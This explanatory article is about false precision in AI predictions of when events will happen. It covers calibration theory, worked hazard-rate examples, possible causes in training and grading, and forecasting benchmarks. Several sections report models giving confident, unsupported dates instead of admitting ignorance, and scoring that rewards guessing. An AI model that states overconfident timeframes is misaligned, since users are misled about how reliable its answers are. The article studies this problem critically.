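# False temporal precision when AI systems predict when events will happen

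## What makes a predicted timeframe too precise

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text to write text of their own. Many of the questions people ask them are about the future. Suppose a user asks when a pill that slows human ageing will go on sale, and the reply is that one will probably arrive "within three to five years". That two-year window excludes both next year and 2040, but the reply gives no basis for it and no indication of how often similar predictions turn out right.

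False temporal precision means giving a timeframe that is narrower, or stated in finer units, than the forecaster's evidence supports. People did this long before chatbots, and most of the concepts for describing it come from statistics, weather forecasting and the psychology of judgment.

### Terms

A timing forecast is any statement about when an event will happen, whether a date, a range, a duration, or a set of probabilities over dates. Its horizon is the time from now to the predicted event or to a stated deadline. *SocietyBench* (2026), a test in which models forecast the course of real events with the names and dates disguised, includes separate questions about the calendar date of a coming event and the probability that an event falls inside a given window. A deadline probability is the probability that an event happens by a given date.

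A forecaster is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone gives a hundred ranges and claims 80% confidence in each, about eighty should contain the true date. The share that do is called the coverage. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the rule that connects the two: "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". The paper also shows that calibration alone is not enough. In its simulation, one imaginary weather forecaster reads the current state of the atmosphere and another issues the same long-run climate figures every day. Both pass the standard calibration check, although the second forecaster's predictions have twice the variance. Likewise, "some time before the year 3000" is a safe answer about the ageing pill, but it is too wide to be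 useful.

Granularity is the size of the unit in which a forecaster gives a time, such as day, month, year or decade.

Censoring occurs when observation ends before the event has happened, so only a lower bound on its date is known. The medical tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* gives the example of cancer patients who have not relapsed when a study closes, whose recorded times underestimate the true times to relapse. Anyone who checks predictions about the ageing pill in 2028 will have the same problem. They could judge all the forecasts if the pill had already arrived, but most would remain open if it had not.

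### A known rate and an unknown date

Suppose a forecaster knows that an event has exactly a 20% chance of happening each year, with the risk constant throughout. The chance that the event hasn't happened after *t* years is 0.8^*t*, which falls to one half at about 3.1 years, the median wait. The central 80% range, which leaves out the shortest and longest tenths of possible waits, runs from about 0.5 to 10.3 years.

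A prediction of "in three to five years" is right only if the event happens after the end of year three and by the end of year five. If the event has a 20% chance of happening in any year, given that it hasn't happened already, the probability of that is 0.8³ − 0.8⁵ = 0.512 − 0.328, or about 18%. The event happens too early 49% of the time and too late 33% of the time.

A prediction of "three to five years" would be wrong more than four times in five, even though that window contains both the median and the average wait, which is about 4.5 years. A forecaster could arrive at it by calculating the average correctly and allowing a little on each side. Even the best two-year window, the next two years, has only a 36% chance of containing the event. The shortest range with an 80% chance of being right starts today and lasts 7.2 years.

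So even a forecaster who knows the rate exactly can't justify a narrow window without evidence that the event is likelier at some times than at others, such as a construction schedule or a clinical trial with a reporting date. In practice, forecasters seldom know the rate. If 5% a year and 35% a year seem equally plausible, the average is still 20%, but the upper end of the central 80% range rises from 10.3 years to about 31, and the chance that the event falls in the three-to-five-year window drops to 12%.

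The discussion so far assumes that the event will eventually happen, but an ageing pill may never arrive. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who may never relapse. *No cure for cure models* describes the usual method, which sets a cured patient's event time to infinity. The paper on *survextrap*, a software package for extrapolating survival data, gives a formula in which the share of people still free of the event levels off at the probability that it never happens, instead of falling to zero. The table applies this to the 20% example, with a 40% chance of "never".

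| By the end of year | Deadline probability if the event must come | Deadline probability with a 40% chance of never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 49% | 29% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 54% |
| 20 | 99% | 59% |

The median wait rises from 3.1 years to 8. The right-hand column never passes 60%, so no finite range of dates has an 80% chance of containing the event. The prediction "within three to five years" is right 11% of the time. Here, a forecaster has to give the probability that the event happens at all before any range of dates makes sense. The chatbot's reply left out this probability.

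### Three separate faults

Overprecision means giving ranges too narrow for their stated confidence. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions, some of them about historical dates. The ranges contained the correct answer 43% of the time. Yaniv and Foster then calculated how many times wider each person's ranges would have to be to reach 95%. The smallest factor was 5, and the median was 17.

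A bare "three to five years" has no stated confidence, so this test can't be applied unless someone asks the model for a percentage or collects many such answers and counts how many were right. Such a range may also not be meant literally. Yaniv and Foster recommend a looser reading, in which the width of a range indicates the size of error to expect. When they had students choose among preset widths, as if answering a friend in casual conversation, 55% of the ranges contained the true value, and in 80% of cases the true value lay within about one and a half widths of the midpoint. The corresponding figures for "three to five years" in the 20% example are 18% and 59%, so the range is too narrow even on the looser reading.

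A forecaster can also choose a unit finer than the evidence supports. A forecast that a factory will open on 14 May 2029 is too precise if the evidence points only to the end of the decade. The clearest measurements of this problem concern past dates. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four models when prominent people were born and died. One small model, Ministral 3 3B, gave correct answers 38% of the time. When the researchers cut its answers back to the year, 75% were correct, so many of its wrong answers had the right year. Adding a hedge does not fix the problem because, as Ellinger and Groh point out, "probably March 10, 1879" does not show whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, had already found that models tend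 to give specific answers that are often wrong.

A day is a very short range, so predicting an exact day and predicting too narrow a range differ only in degree. But a reader may not notice that a forecaster who gives a date is claiming any precision, because the date only implies a width, whereas a range states it.

The remaining fault is a timeframe with no evidence behind it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim "overcommitted" when the evidence does not support its level of detail, and one of its examples is a correctly identified event with an unsupported date. The paper's remedy is to keep the claim, make it less specific, or leave it out. When there is no evidence about timing, the timeframe should be left out, because any particular range wider than "three to five years" would be just as unfounded. One sign of this fault is that a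 model gives the same timeframe for unrelated events. If it gives three to five years for the ageing pill, for commercial fusion power and for conversation with whales, the phrase probably reflects its style of answering and not evidence about any of the three. A chatbot with no evidence about timing can write "I cannot say when", much as students in the grain-scale study could circle the entire scale when they knew nothing about a question. The students did so for 16% of their answers.

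### Honest misses and wrong birthdays

A forecast can miss without having any of these faults. The forecaster who knows the 20% rate and gives a range of 0.5 to 10.3 years at 80% confidence should expect to miss one time in five, so an event in year twelve does not show that the forecast was flawed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an election in which a candidate with a 70% chance loses, where it is hard to tell poor judgment from bad luck. Only a large batch of forecasts can distinguish the two.

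According to the United States Geological Survey, two seismologists predicted in 1985, with 95% confidence, that a moderate earthquake would strike near Parkfield, California, between 1985 and 1993. They relied on a pattern of roughly one such earthquake every 22 years since 1857. The next one, of magnitude 6, did not come until 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006) judged the prediction a failure in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*.

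In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, Savage (1993) identified the flaw in the forecast eleven years before the earthquake happened. The forecast extrapolated from five of the six earthquakes on record, omitting the one in 1934, which did not fit the regular spacing. Savage added that even if the earthquake came soon, less contrived hypotheses would explain it better. The 95% probability would have been unjustified even if the earthquake had come on time. The window was narrow because the forecast assumed that earthquakes came at regular intervals. If one knows only that they come every 22 years on average, with a constant risk, a nine-year window has about a one in three chance of including the next one.

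Giving a wrong date for a past event is a related but different error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports asking a model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, and telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. As with the faults above, the model had no support for the day it named. Better retrieval can correct this error because a search can find the birthday, but no record yet exists of when the ageing pill will go on sale, so retrieval can only improve the evidence for a forecaster's estimate.

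### What precision is worth

Vague forecasts can mislead too. Friedman and colleagues describe how, in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the odds of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good. Foreign-policy analysts have nonetheless long defended vagueness, and Friedman and colleagues cite an intelligence textbook's question about what could really separate a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance.

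Friedman and colleagues tested the textbook's suspicion on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers, covering 380 geopolitical questions. Some forecasts gave the probability of an event before a deadline, such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. They rounded the forecasts into coarser bins and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability, so lower is better. Rounding everything into two bins, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", made the average score 31% worse. With seven equal bins, untrained individuals' scores became only 0.5% worse, while those of the superforecasters, the top 2% of performers, became 40% worse on average and 10% worse at the median. Part of that gap arises because the superforecasters' scores were so low to begin with that a small loss is large in proportion. Still, fine distinctions made the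 superforecasters' forecasts more accurate and added very little to the accuracy of untrained individuals' forecasts.

This is good evidence that precision in a forecast can be meaningful, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict the year of a distant event. The study rounded probabilities rather than dates, and its forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the questions closed.

Listeners also want precision. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes a trade-off in which a coarser estimate is more likely to be accurate but less informative. In one experiment, people compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". Although they knew the true figure was 159, 90% preferred the narrow, incorrect range to the wide, correct one. Yaniv and Foster also noted that a listener can see at once whether an estimate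 is informative but learns only later whether it was accurate. A listener given a forecast of three to five years may have to wait that long to check it.

A scoring rule can weigh the value of a more precise date against the risk of being wrong. Ellinger and Groh's rule gives a wrong answer −1, no answer 0, and a correct answer more credit the more precise it is, with 0.54 for a year and 1 for a day. A model that is certain of the year should therefore name the day only if it is at least 77% sure of it. Cutting Ministral's dates back to the year raised its average score from −0.24 to +0.15, though the gain is slightly overstated because the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which one scored best. Ministral gained because so much of its detail was guesswork, whereas the superforecasters lost accuracy when their forecasts were made coarser because their detail was informative.

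That comparison is a better test of false precision than any rule about round numbers. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the worry that "a 12% chance" of a declared famine implies accuracy to the nearest percent. It recommends keeping the 12% and stating separately how firm the guess is. The same applies to timeframes. In the 20% example, "a median wait of 3.1 years" and "a 67% chance by the end of year five" are both more exact than "within three to five years", and a forecaster who knows the rate can justify both. The forecaster cannot justify the three-to-five-year window, because it implies knowledge of when the event will come that the rate does not provide.

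## Why a language model might invent a timeframe

A forecaster who knows only the yearly rate can't justify "within three to five years", and a chatbot asked about the ageing pill may know even less. Six mechanisms could still lead it to give such a timeframe. Most of the evidence for them comes from other tasks, such as answering trivia or simulating surveys, so we have to infer that they also apply to forecasts of events.

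### Timelines copied from human writing

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in its training text. Developers then adjust it in post-training to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The pretraining text includes many timelines, such as company roadmaps and news features about drugs in development. None of it records when the ageing pill went on sale, so a model completing the sentence "the pill will go on sale in" can draw only on how people have finished similar sentences.

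Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a theory of a closely related case, in which a model lacks a fact about the past. They prove that pretraining produces false statements even when the text contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. In their simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It has learned what a birthday looks like without learning which date belongs to which person, and it could learn the usual form of a technology forecast in the same way.

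If this is what happens, a model's estimates should resemble human timelines even where those don't apply, such as when it predicts how long its own work will take. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that coding agents often take minutes to re-implement programs that would take people hours or days. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would take to do 68 tasks, most of which they finished in seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, and many of the estimates would have been reasonable for a person doing the work. But two small open models underestimated, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration, which human timelines don't explain. Models also have no access to elapsed time, so they were guessing, and the results only weakly support a claim about how models predict world events.

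Copying timeframes from other texts can make a model's dates wrong in either direction. The dates will be too early if the model copies optimistic press releases, and may be too late if it copies cautious engineers.

### One date drawn from a spread

In the example with a 20% chance each year, the event has a 20% chance of happening in the first year, 16% in the second and 12.8% in the third. The first year is the most likely single year, so a model that picks the most likely year will answer "next year" and be wrong 80% of the time.

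That is still the best single-year guess. A model that drew a year at random from the correct distribution would be right only about 11% of the time. The problem is giving a single year at all, and it shrinks with longer units of time and grows with shorter ones. The most likely decade, the first, would be right 89% of the time, and the most likely day, tomorrow, would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

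If a model drew its answers at random from a distribution, asking the same question repeatedly would at least reveal the spread. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that post-trained models don't answer this way. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 separate requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five tasks of this kind, matching the target would have required moving an average of 52% of the probability in the repeated answers, compared with 3% in the descriptions.

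Post-training seems to make the collapse worse. In the OLMo-2 family, whose intermediate versions are public, Jang and colleagues measured a mismatch of 24% after pretraining, then 32%, 41% and 44% after successive stages of post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu, which also found that training on preferences between answers reduced variety. Unlike Jang and colleagues, Liu found that the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, preserved variety.

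None of these experiments involved asking a model for dates. If the same thing happens with forecasts, a model should name the same year every time it is asked for one, but give a reasonable spread when asked for the probability of each year. Its single answers would also tend to be early, because waiting times often have a long tail of late outcomes, which puts the most likely date before the median.

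However, under a constant risk, the most likely two-year window is the next two years, not "three to five years". A model that gives the latter answer may be producing the most likely phrase rather than the most likely date, in which case the explanation depends on human writing after all.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". The paper's example is a model that answers "September 30" when it has grounds only for "Sometime in autumn". Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so the scores can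 shape a model even if nobody trains it on the tests.

Suppose an examiner in the 20% example gives one point for naming the exact year and nothing for any other answer. "Next year" scores 0.2 points on average, and "I cannot say when" scores nothing. "Within ten years" also scores nothing, although it is true 89% of the time. If the examiner also deducts a point for each wrong answer, "next year" averages −0.6 and "I cannot say when" becomes the better reply.

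Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, yet its accuracy score was slightly lower. This shows that the score rewards guessing, but not that o4-mini learned to guess because of it.

Models also tend to keep guessing when errors are heavily penalized. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, and no model declined any question. On harder graduate-level science questions, some models did decline, and GPT-4o did so 21% of the time under the heaviest penalty.

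Training experiments test the cause more directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several ways of rewarding a model. Before training, the model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 53 percentage points. Rewarding only correct answers reduced the gap to 46 points, while two rewards that also scored the stated confidence reduced it to 6 and 12 points. Most of the overconfidence therefore remained after correctness-only training, which had not caused it.

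The grading account has a further gap when applied to forecasts. Nobody can grade a prediction about the ageing pill until the pill arrives, so the habit of guessing would have to carry over from questions with known answers. The account predicts that a model will give a specific date where "I cannot say" would be more honest. It predicts early dates only to the extent that exact grading makes the most likely year the best guess.

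### Raters and reward models that mark down doubt

During post-training, raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. If the raters dislike hedges, the chatbot can learn to leave them out.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the human preference data was biased against answers that express uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested the reward models themselves by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score.

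Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

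A preference for direct answers isn't necessarily a preference for narrow dates. Some evidence for a preference for narrow dates comes from work on language models as judges of other models' answers. *OffsetBias* (2024) introduced the term "concreteness bias" for judges' tendency to find answers more credible when they contain specific details such as numbers, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still includes it in a benchmark of judges' biases. But a result in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) seems to point the other way. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, and reward models chose the vague versions much more often than people did.

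These results may be compatible. The vague answers in that study, such as "Exercise helps with weight", were imprecise but unhedged. Reward models might therefore score "some time in the coming decades", stated flatly, above "three to five years, but this is a guess". If so, their scoring helps explain why a timeframe comes without a warning more than why it is narrow. None of these studies compared answers that differed only in the width of a predicted window, and nothing in them suggests a bias towards early or late dates.

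### An out-of-date sense of the present

The date meant by "in three years" depends on what the forecaster thinks today's date is. A model's training text ends at a cutoff, often a year or more before someone uses the model. Operators can correct for this gap by putting the current date in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested how far such corrections reach. They asked each model for the current year directly, using ten differently worded prompts. They also gave it fragments such as "In 2019 there" and checked whether it continued with a past-tense verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). They defined the model's implied present as the first year for which the past tense was no longer the more likely continuation.

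Across 13 pretrained models, the implied present was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. Answers to the direct question were much less stable until post-training. One version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gave an average year of 2011, with a spread of 15 years across prompts. After the first stage of post-training, it answered 2023 every time.

The researchers then tried to change both the year the model states and the present its verb tenses imply. They fine-tuned the same small model with the current year in its system prompt and tested it on each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. Its stated year matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched only 1.7% of the time, and its implied present always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the other models tested. Its stated year was always correct, and its tenses matched 53% of the time.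 Fine-tuning on text with all the years shifted moved the implied present to the target in one case out of eight. Editing the model's weights directly brought the implied present within six years of all eight targets but left the stated year at about 2023.

So a model can state the right year and still have some language habits from an earlier one. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not ask the models for forecasts, so any effect of these habits on predicted dates is conjecture. The largest model they tested has 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

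If the older habit does matter, the direction of the error depends on the event and on how the model words its answer. For example, a model that reasons as if the year were 2023 might say that a bridge due to open in 2030 will open "in seven years". A reader in 2026 would then expect it to open in 2033, three years too late. If the model had answered "in 2030" instead, the reader would have had the right date.

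The reverse happens when the annual risk is a constant 20%. Counting from 2023, the median date falls early in 2026. If the event still hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the median wait from then is another 3.1 years, so "around 2026" is too early while "in about three years" happens to be right. Either way, the error is about as large as the gap between the year the model assumes it is and the actual year. That matters a good deal over three years but very little over fifty, and it doesn't affect how wide a range should be.

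### A view of only part of the distribution

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) propose in *LLMs are Overconfident* that a model answers a question as if one slice of its own probability distribution were the whole distribution. They call this the perception tunnel. Each slice holds a fixed share of the probability, β, and its position varies at random from one request to the next.

Suppose that β is 65% in the 20% example. A model asked for an 80% range would give the central 80% of its slice, which holds only 52% of the full probability. The range would run from 0.3 to 3.9 years if the slice lies at the early end, and from 2.4 to 12.2 years if it lies at the late end. The late range is about as wide as the correct range of 0.5 to 10.3 years, but it still has only a 52% chance of containing the event. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helps, because coverage can never exceed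 65%. On average the slices favour neither early nor late dates, so the theory predicts overprecision but no bias in either direction.

Epstein and colleagues observed such a ceiling when they asked models for ranges on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. But they devised the theory to explain that pattern, and they describe it as an assumption and a hypothesis. A model that ignored the requested percentage and always gave the same sort of range would also produce a similar ceiling.

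The theory predicts that if someone asks for an 80% range many times, the tenth percentile of the lower ends and the ninetieth percentile of the upper ends should together recover the correct range, whatever the value of β. Testing this on forecasts would require asking each question many times, for a large set of events whose dates later became known.

### Telling the causes apart

| Proposed cause | Expected error in a timing forecast | Observation that would support it |
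|---|---|---|
| Human timelines | Early or late, depending on the writers | The same window for unrelated events that people write about in similar terms |
| One date from a spread | Too narrow, and often early | One year on every request, but a spread when asked for yearly probabilities |
| Grading | A date in place of "I cannot say" | More refusals to name a date after training that penalises wrong answers |
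| Raters and reward models | A missing hedge | A lower reward for the same window once a hedge is added |
| Out-of-date present | Early or late by a few years at most | A horizon that stays the same when the supplied date changes, for an event with a fixed date |
| Perception tunnel | Too narrow, with no lean | Ranges that move between requests and recover the right coverage when combined |

All six explanations are still conjecture when applied to forecasts of world events. The underlying behaviour is best documented for reward models, which several groups have tested over more than two years, and for the collapse onto one answer, which Jang and colleagues reproduced in several model families. The grading argument is sound as a matter of incentives, but it is unclear how much of a model's guessing it explains. The perception tunnel has the least support.

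Several of these causes could affect the same reply. The model could learn "three to five years" from human writing, post-training could make it repeat that range on every request, and the reward model could lead it to drop the warning that the range is a guess. The collapse and the perception tunnel are harder to combine, because the collapse would produce the same answer each time while the perception tunnel would produce ranges that shift. Asking a model the same timing question a hundred times would help to separate them without waiting for the event.

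## Forecasting tests that ask for a date or a deadline probability

Several forecasting tests now compare models' answers with actual events on a large scale. This shows whether the answers are right, whereas repeating a question can show only how consistent they are. Most of the tests' questions take the form "will X happen by date Y?", and on these the best AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters.

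Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, which continually adds new questions and compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). It also reported none for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, though the p-values were lower (0.14 to 0.16). *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that organises superforecasters, points out that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. The Institute also lists this as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

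The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs live contests between AI bots and ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the bot team by an average of 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their latest lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, the platform's open contest, and bots held three of the top five places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans.

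The leading entrants are mostly specialised systems that search the news and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. He also writes that researchers still need to learn how performance declines on less traditional kinds of question. One such kind simply asks when an event will happen, and the headline results hardly cover it.

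### The date inside the question

A typical question in the spring 2026 Metaculus contest was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. The question's writer had chosen the date, and the bots had to estimate how likely a filing was by then. A bot could do that well without any clear idea of when OpenAI would file.

A forecast for a single deadline gives only one point on the curve of probability over time. Suppose two forecasters both give a 67% chance that an event happens within five years. One assumes the constant 20% annual risk of the earlier examples. The other expects a decision in year five, with a 67% chance of success and no later opportunity. They will get the same score on the five-year question whatever happens, but for a three-year deadline the first would answer 49% and the second 0%.

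The choice of deadline can also help forecasters, because it affects how often questions resolve as "yes". In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Only 29% resolved as "yes", close to the roughly 30% on Metaculus. A forecaster who knew only that figure could always answer 29% and get a Brier score of about 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. Its score clearly reflected a great deal of information about the individual events, but knowing how often such questions resolve as "yes" would have been enough to gain more than a third of its advantage over the 50% answer.

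Metaculus instructs its own bots to write down, before answering, how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed, and reminds them that the world changes slowly most of the time. This is good advice when the deadline is ten weeks away, because the answer is usually "no". But a question about when an anti-ageing pill will go on sale has no deadline, so a bot can't default to "no".

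ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on its market questions, so they start with a probability as well as a date. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that by August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it.

Many of the remaining questions have no uncertainty about timing. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) separates "time-fixed" events, which resolve at a scheduled moment, from "time-varying" ones, which can happen at any point. A question about how many cars Tesla delivers in a quarter is time-fixed, as are ForecastBench's questions about the later values of share prices and economic series. Skill at these questions may be only weak evidence of skill at the one about the ageing pill.

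### Naming the day

*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents FOReCAst, an early attempt to test dates directly, built from 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions. Of these, 139 asked when something would happen, and a model had to answer each with a single year, month and day. It could not answer "late 2026" or "I cannot say when", so it had to give an exact date even if the evidence did not support one.

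In a table of example questions, the researchers list 1 August 2024 as the resolution of "When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?", with a confidence of 0.85. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The entry is presumably a placeholder, but it is written the same way as a real date.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, but most gave too few usable numbers. The researchers instead calculated a confidence score from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. They turned each score into a bell curve around the predicted date, which was narrower when confidence was higher.

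A bell curve is a poor fit for waiting times because it extends equally far in both directions. In the 20% example, a bell curve with the right mean and spread would put about 16% of its probability on dates that have already passed. FOReCAst also compares each model's curve with a second one centred on the date the event happened. The width of that second curve depends on how much probability Metaculus users had given that date. A model can get a perfect score only by predicting the right day, so one that correctly rated the date as very uncertain would still lose points for missing it.

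On an error scale that runs from 0 for the exact date towards 1 for a distant one, 12 of the 13 models averaged between 0.97 and 1.00. The exception, at 0.87, was a version of OLMo-2 that the researchers could test on only four questions. Each question had to concern events after the model's training cutoff, so even the oldest models had only 26. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to small open models from 2024, so the results are almost no evidence about current models. The scale also compresses large errors, so a score near 1 means that a date was far off, but the error could be months or decades.

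Another weakness of FOReCAst, which would affect even a strong model, is that it includes only resolved questions. This tends to leave out events that are taking a long time. Suppose someone tracks many events, each with a 20% annual risk, and stops after three years. About 49% will have happened, all of them before the true median of 3.1 years, so a forecaster who correctly gave that median would appear too late every time. An overoptimistic forecaster who answered "in 15 months" would appear unbiased, because about half of the recorded events would have happened by then. *Time preference effects in forecasting* cites a result by Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) that any scheme that weights forecasts by how events turned out will distort the forecasts it rewards.

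### Dates for disguised events

*SocietyBench*, from August 2026, tests much stronger models. Its questions come from five real stories: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ban on TikTok, the threat to delist the computer maker Super Micro from Nasdaq, and President Trump's tariffs. The researchers cut each story off at 25 points, for 125 in total. At each point, a model reads what has happened so far and answers date and probability questions about what comes next.

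The researchers disguised the names and shifted every date in a story by the same amount, up to 180 days, so that models couldn't rely on memorized events. When they restored the real names and dates, the models' probability scores rose by only one point out of 100 on average, so memorization seems to have had little effect.

On the date questions, the scoring covers only events that happened within 90 days of the cutoff, so a model's prediction never has to account for the chance that an event might not happen or might take ten years. The 90 days form three periods of about 30 days. If an event happens on day 15 and the model predicts day 20, the error is five days, so the scoring formula draws a band reaching five days to either side of the true date. The band covers ten of the period's 30 days, and the model loses a third of the points. An error of 15 days loses all of them, and so does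 an error of two years. If the event happens on the first day of a period, the same five-day error loses only a sixth of the points, because half of the band falls outside the period.

Both the date score and the probability score run up to 100.

| Model | Date score | Probability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9 | 62.5 |
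| Kimi K2.5 | 63.6 | 63.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 62.6 | 64.3 |

GPT-5.5's average loss on dates equals the loss from an error of about four days in the middle of a period, or eight days at its edge. This is accurate enough to be useful over three months.

The lower scores are harder to interpret. The paper compares them with the score of a guesser who always names the middle of the correct 30-day period, which it puts at roughly 50 points. But under the formula, 50 is the lowest score this guesser can get on any event. If the true dates fall evenly across each period, the guesser averages about 62, which is close to the scores of the three weakest models. However, the guesser starts with the correct period, which the models apparently have to work out.

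A good record on deadline probabilities doesn't guarantee good date predictions, or vice versa. Claude Opus 4.8 has the second-best date score but shares the worst probability score, while Gemini 3.5 Flash is second-best on probabilities and third on dates. When the researchers had several copies of Doubao debate each other, its probability score fell by 5.8 points and its date score by 0.1. However, six models and five stories are a small basis for a general rule. On the tariff story alone, GPT-5.5 and Kimi differ by 21 points on dates, and much of the sample consists of the same few stories forecast from different days.

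Claude's results suggest one reason for the gap. On the probability questions, it scored 84.3 for events that did not happen and only 46.4 for events that did, so it leaned far too heavily toward predicting that events would not happen. Date questions assume that the event happens, so this bias does not lower its score on them.

The probability score rewards false certainty. It is the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who answers 30% is off by 0.42 on average, while one who answers 0% is off by 0.30. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting their real belief. The researchers rescored all the answers with two proper rules, and the models' ranking did not change. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Doubao widened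 from 11 points to 13.4 under one rule and 19.6 under the other, because the weaker models made more confident errors.

PolyBench (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) also measures date errors in days. *SocietyBench* calls it the only earlier work to do so, but FOReCAst did the same the year before, though it then compressed the errors. PolyBench uses short-term contracts from the prediction market Polymarket, so it too covers only near events.

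### Growing windows

Almost half of SocietyBench's probability questions ask about the same event in windows that grow from 7 to 90 days. These questions are the hardest part of the test, and without them the six models' average score would be 7.2 points higher. The researchers attribute the difficulty to models overestimating the chance that whatever currently dominates the news will continue in the near future.

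A shorter window calls for a lower probability. If an event has a 30% chance of happening within 90 days and the risk is constant, its chance of happening within the first 7 days is only 2.7%. A model given ten recent reports about an imminent ruling could easily output 20% for those 7 days.

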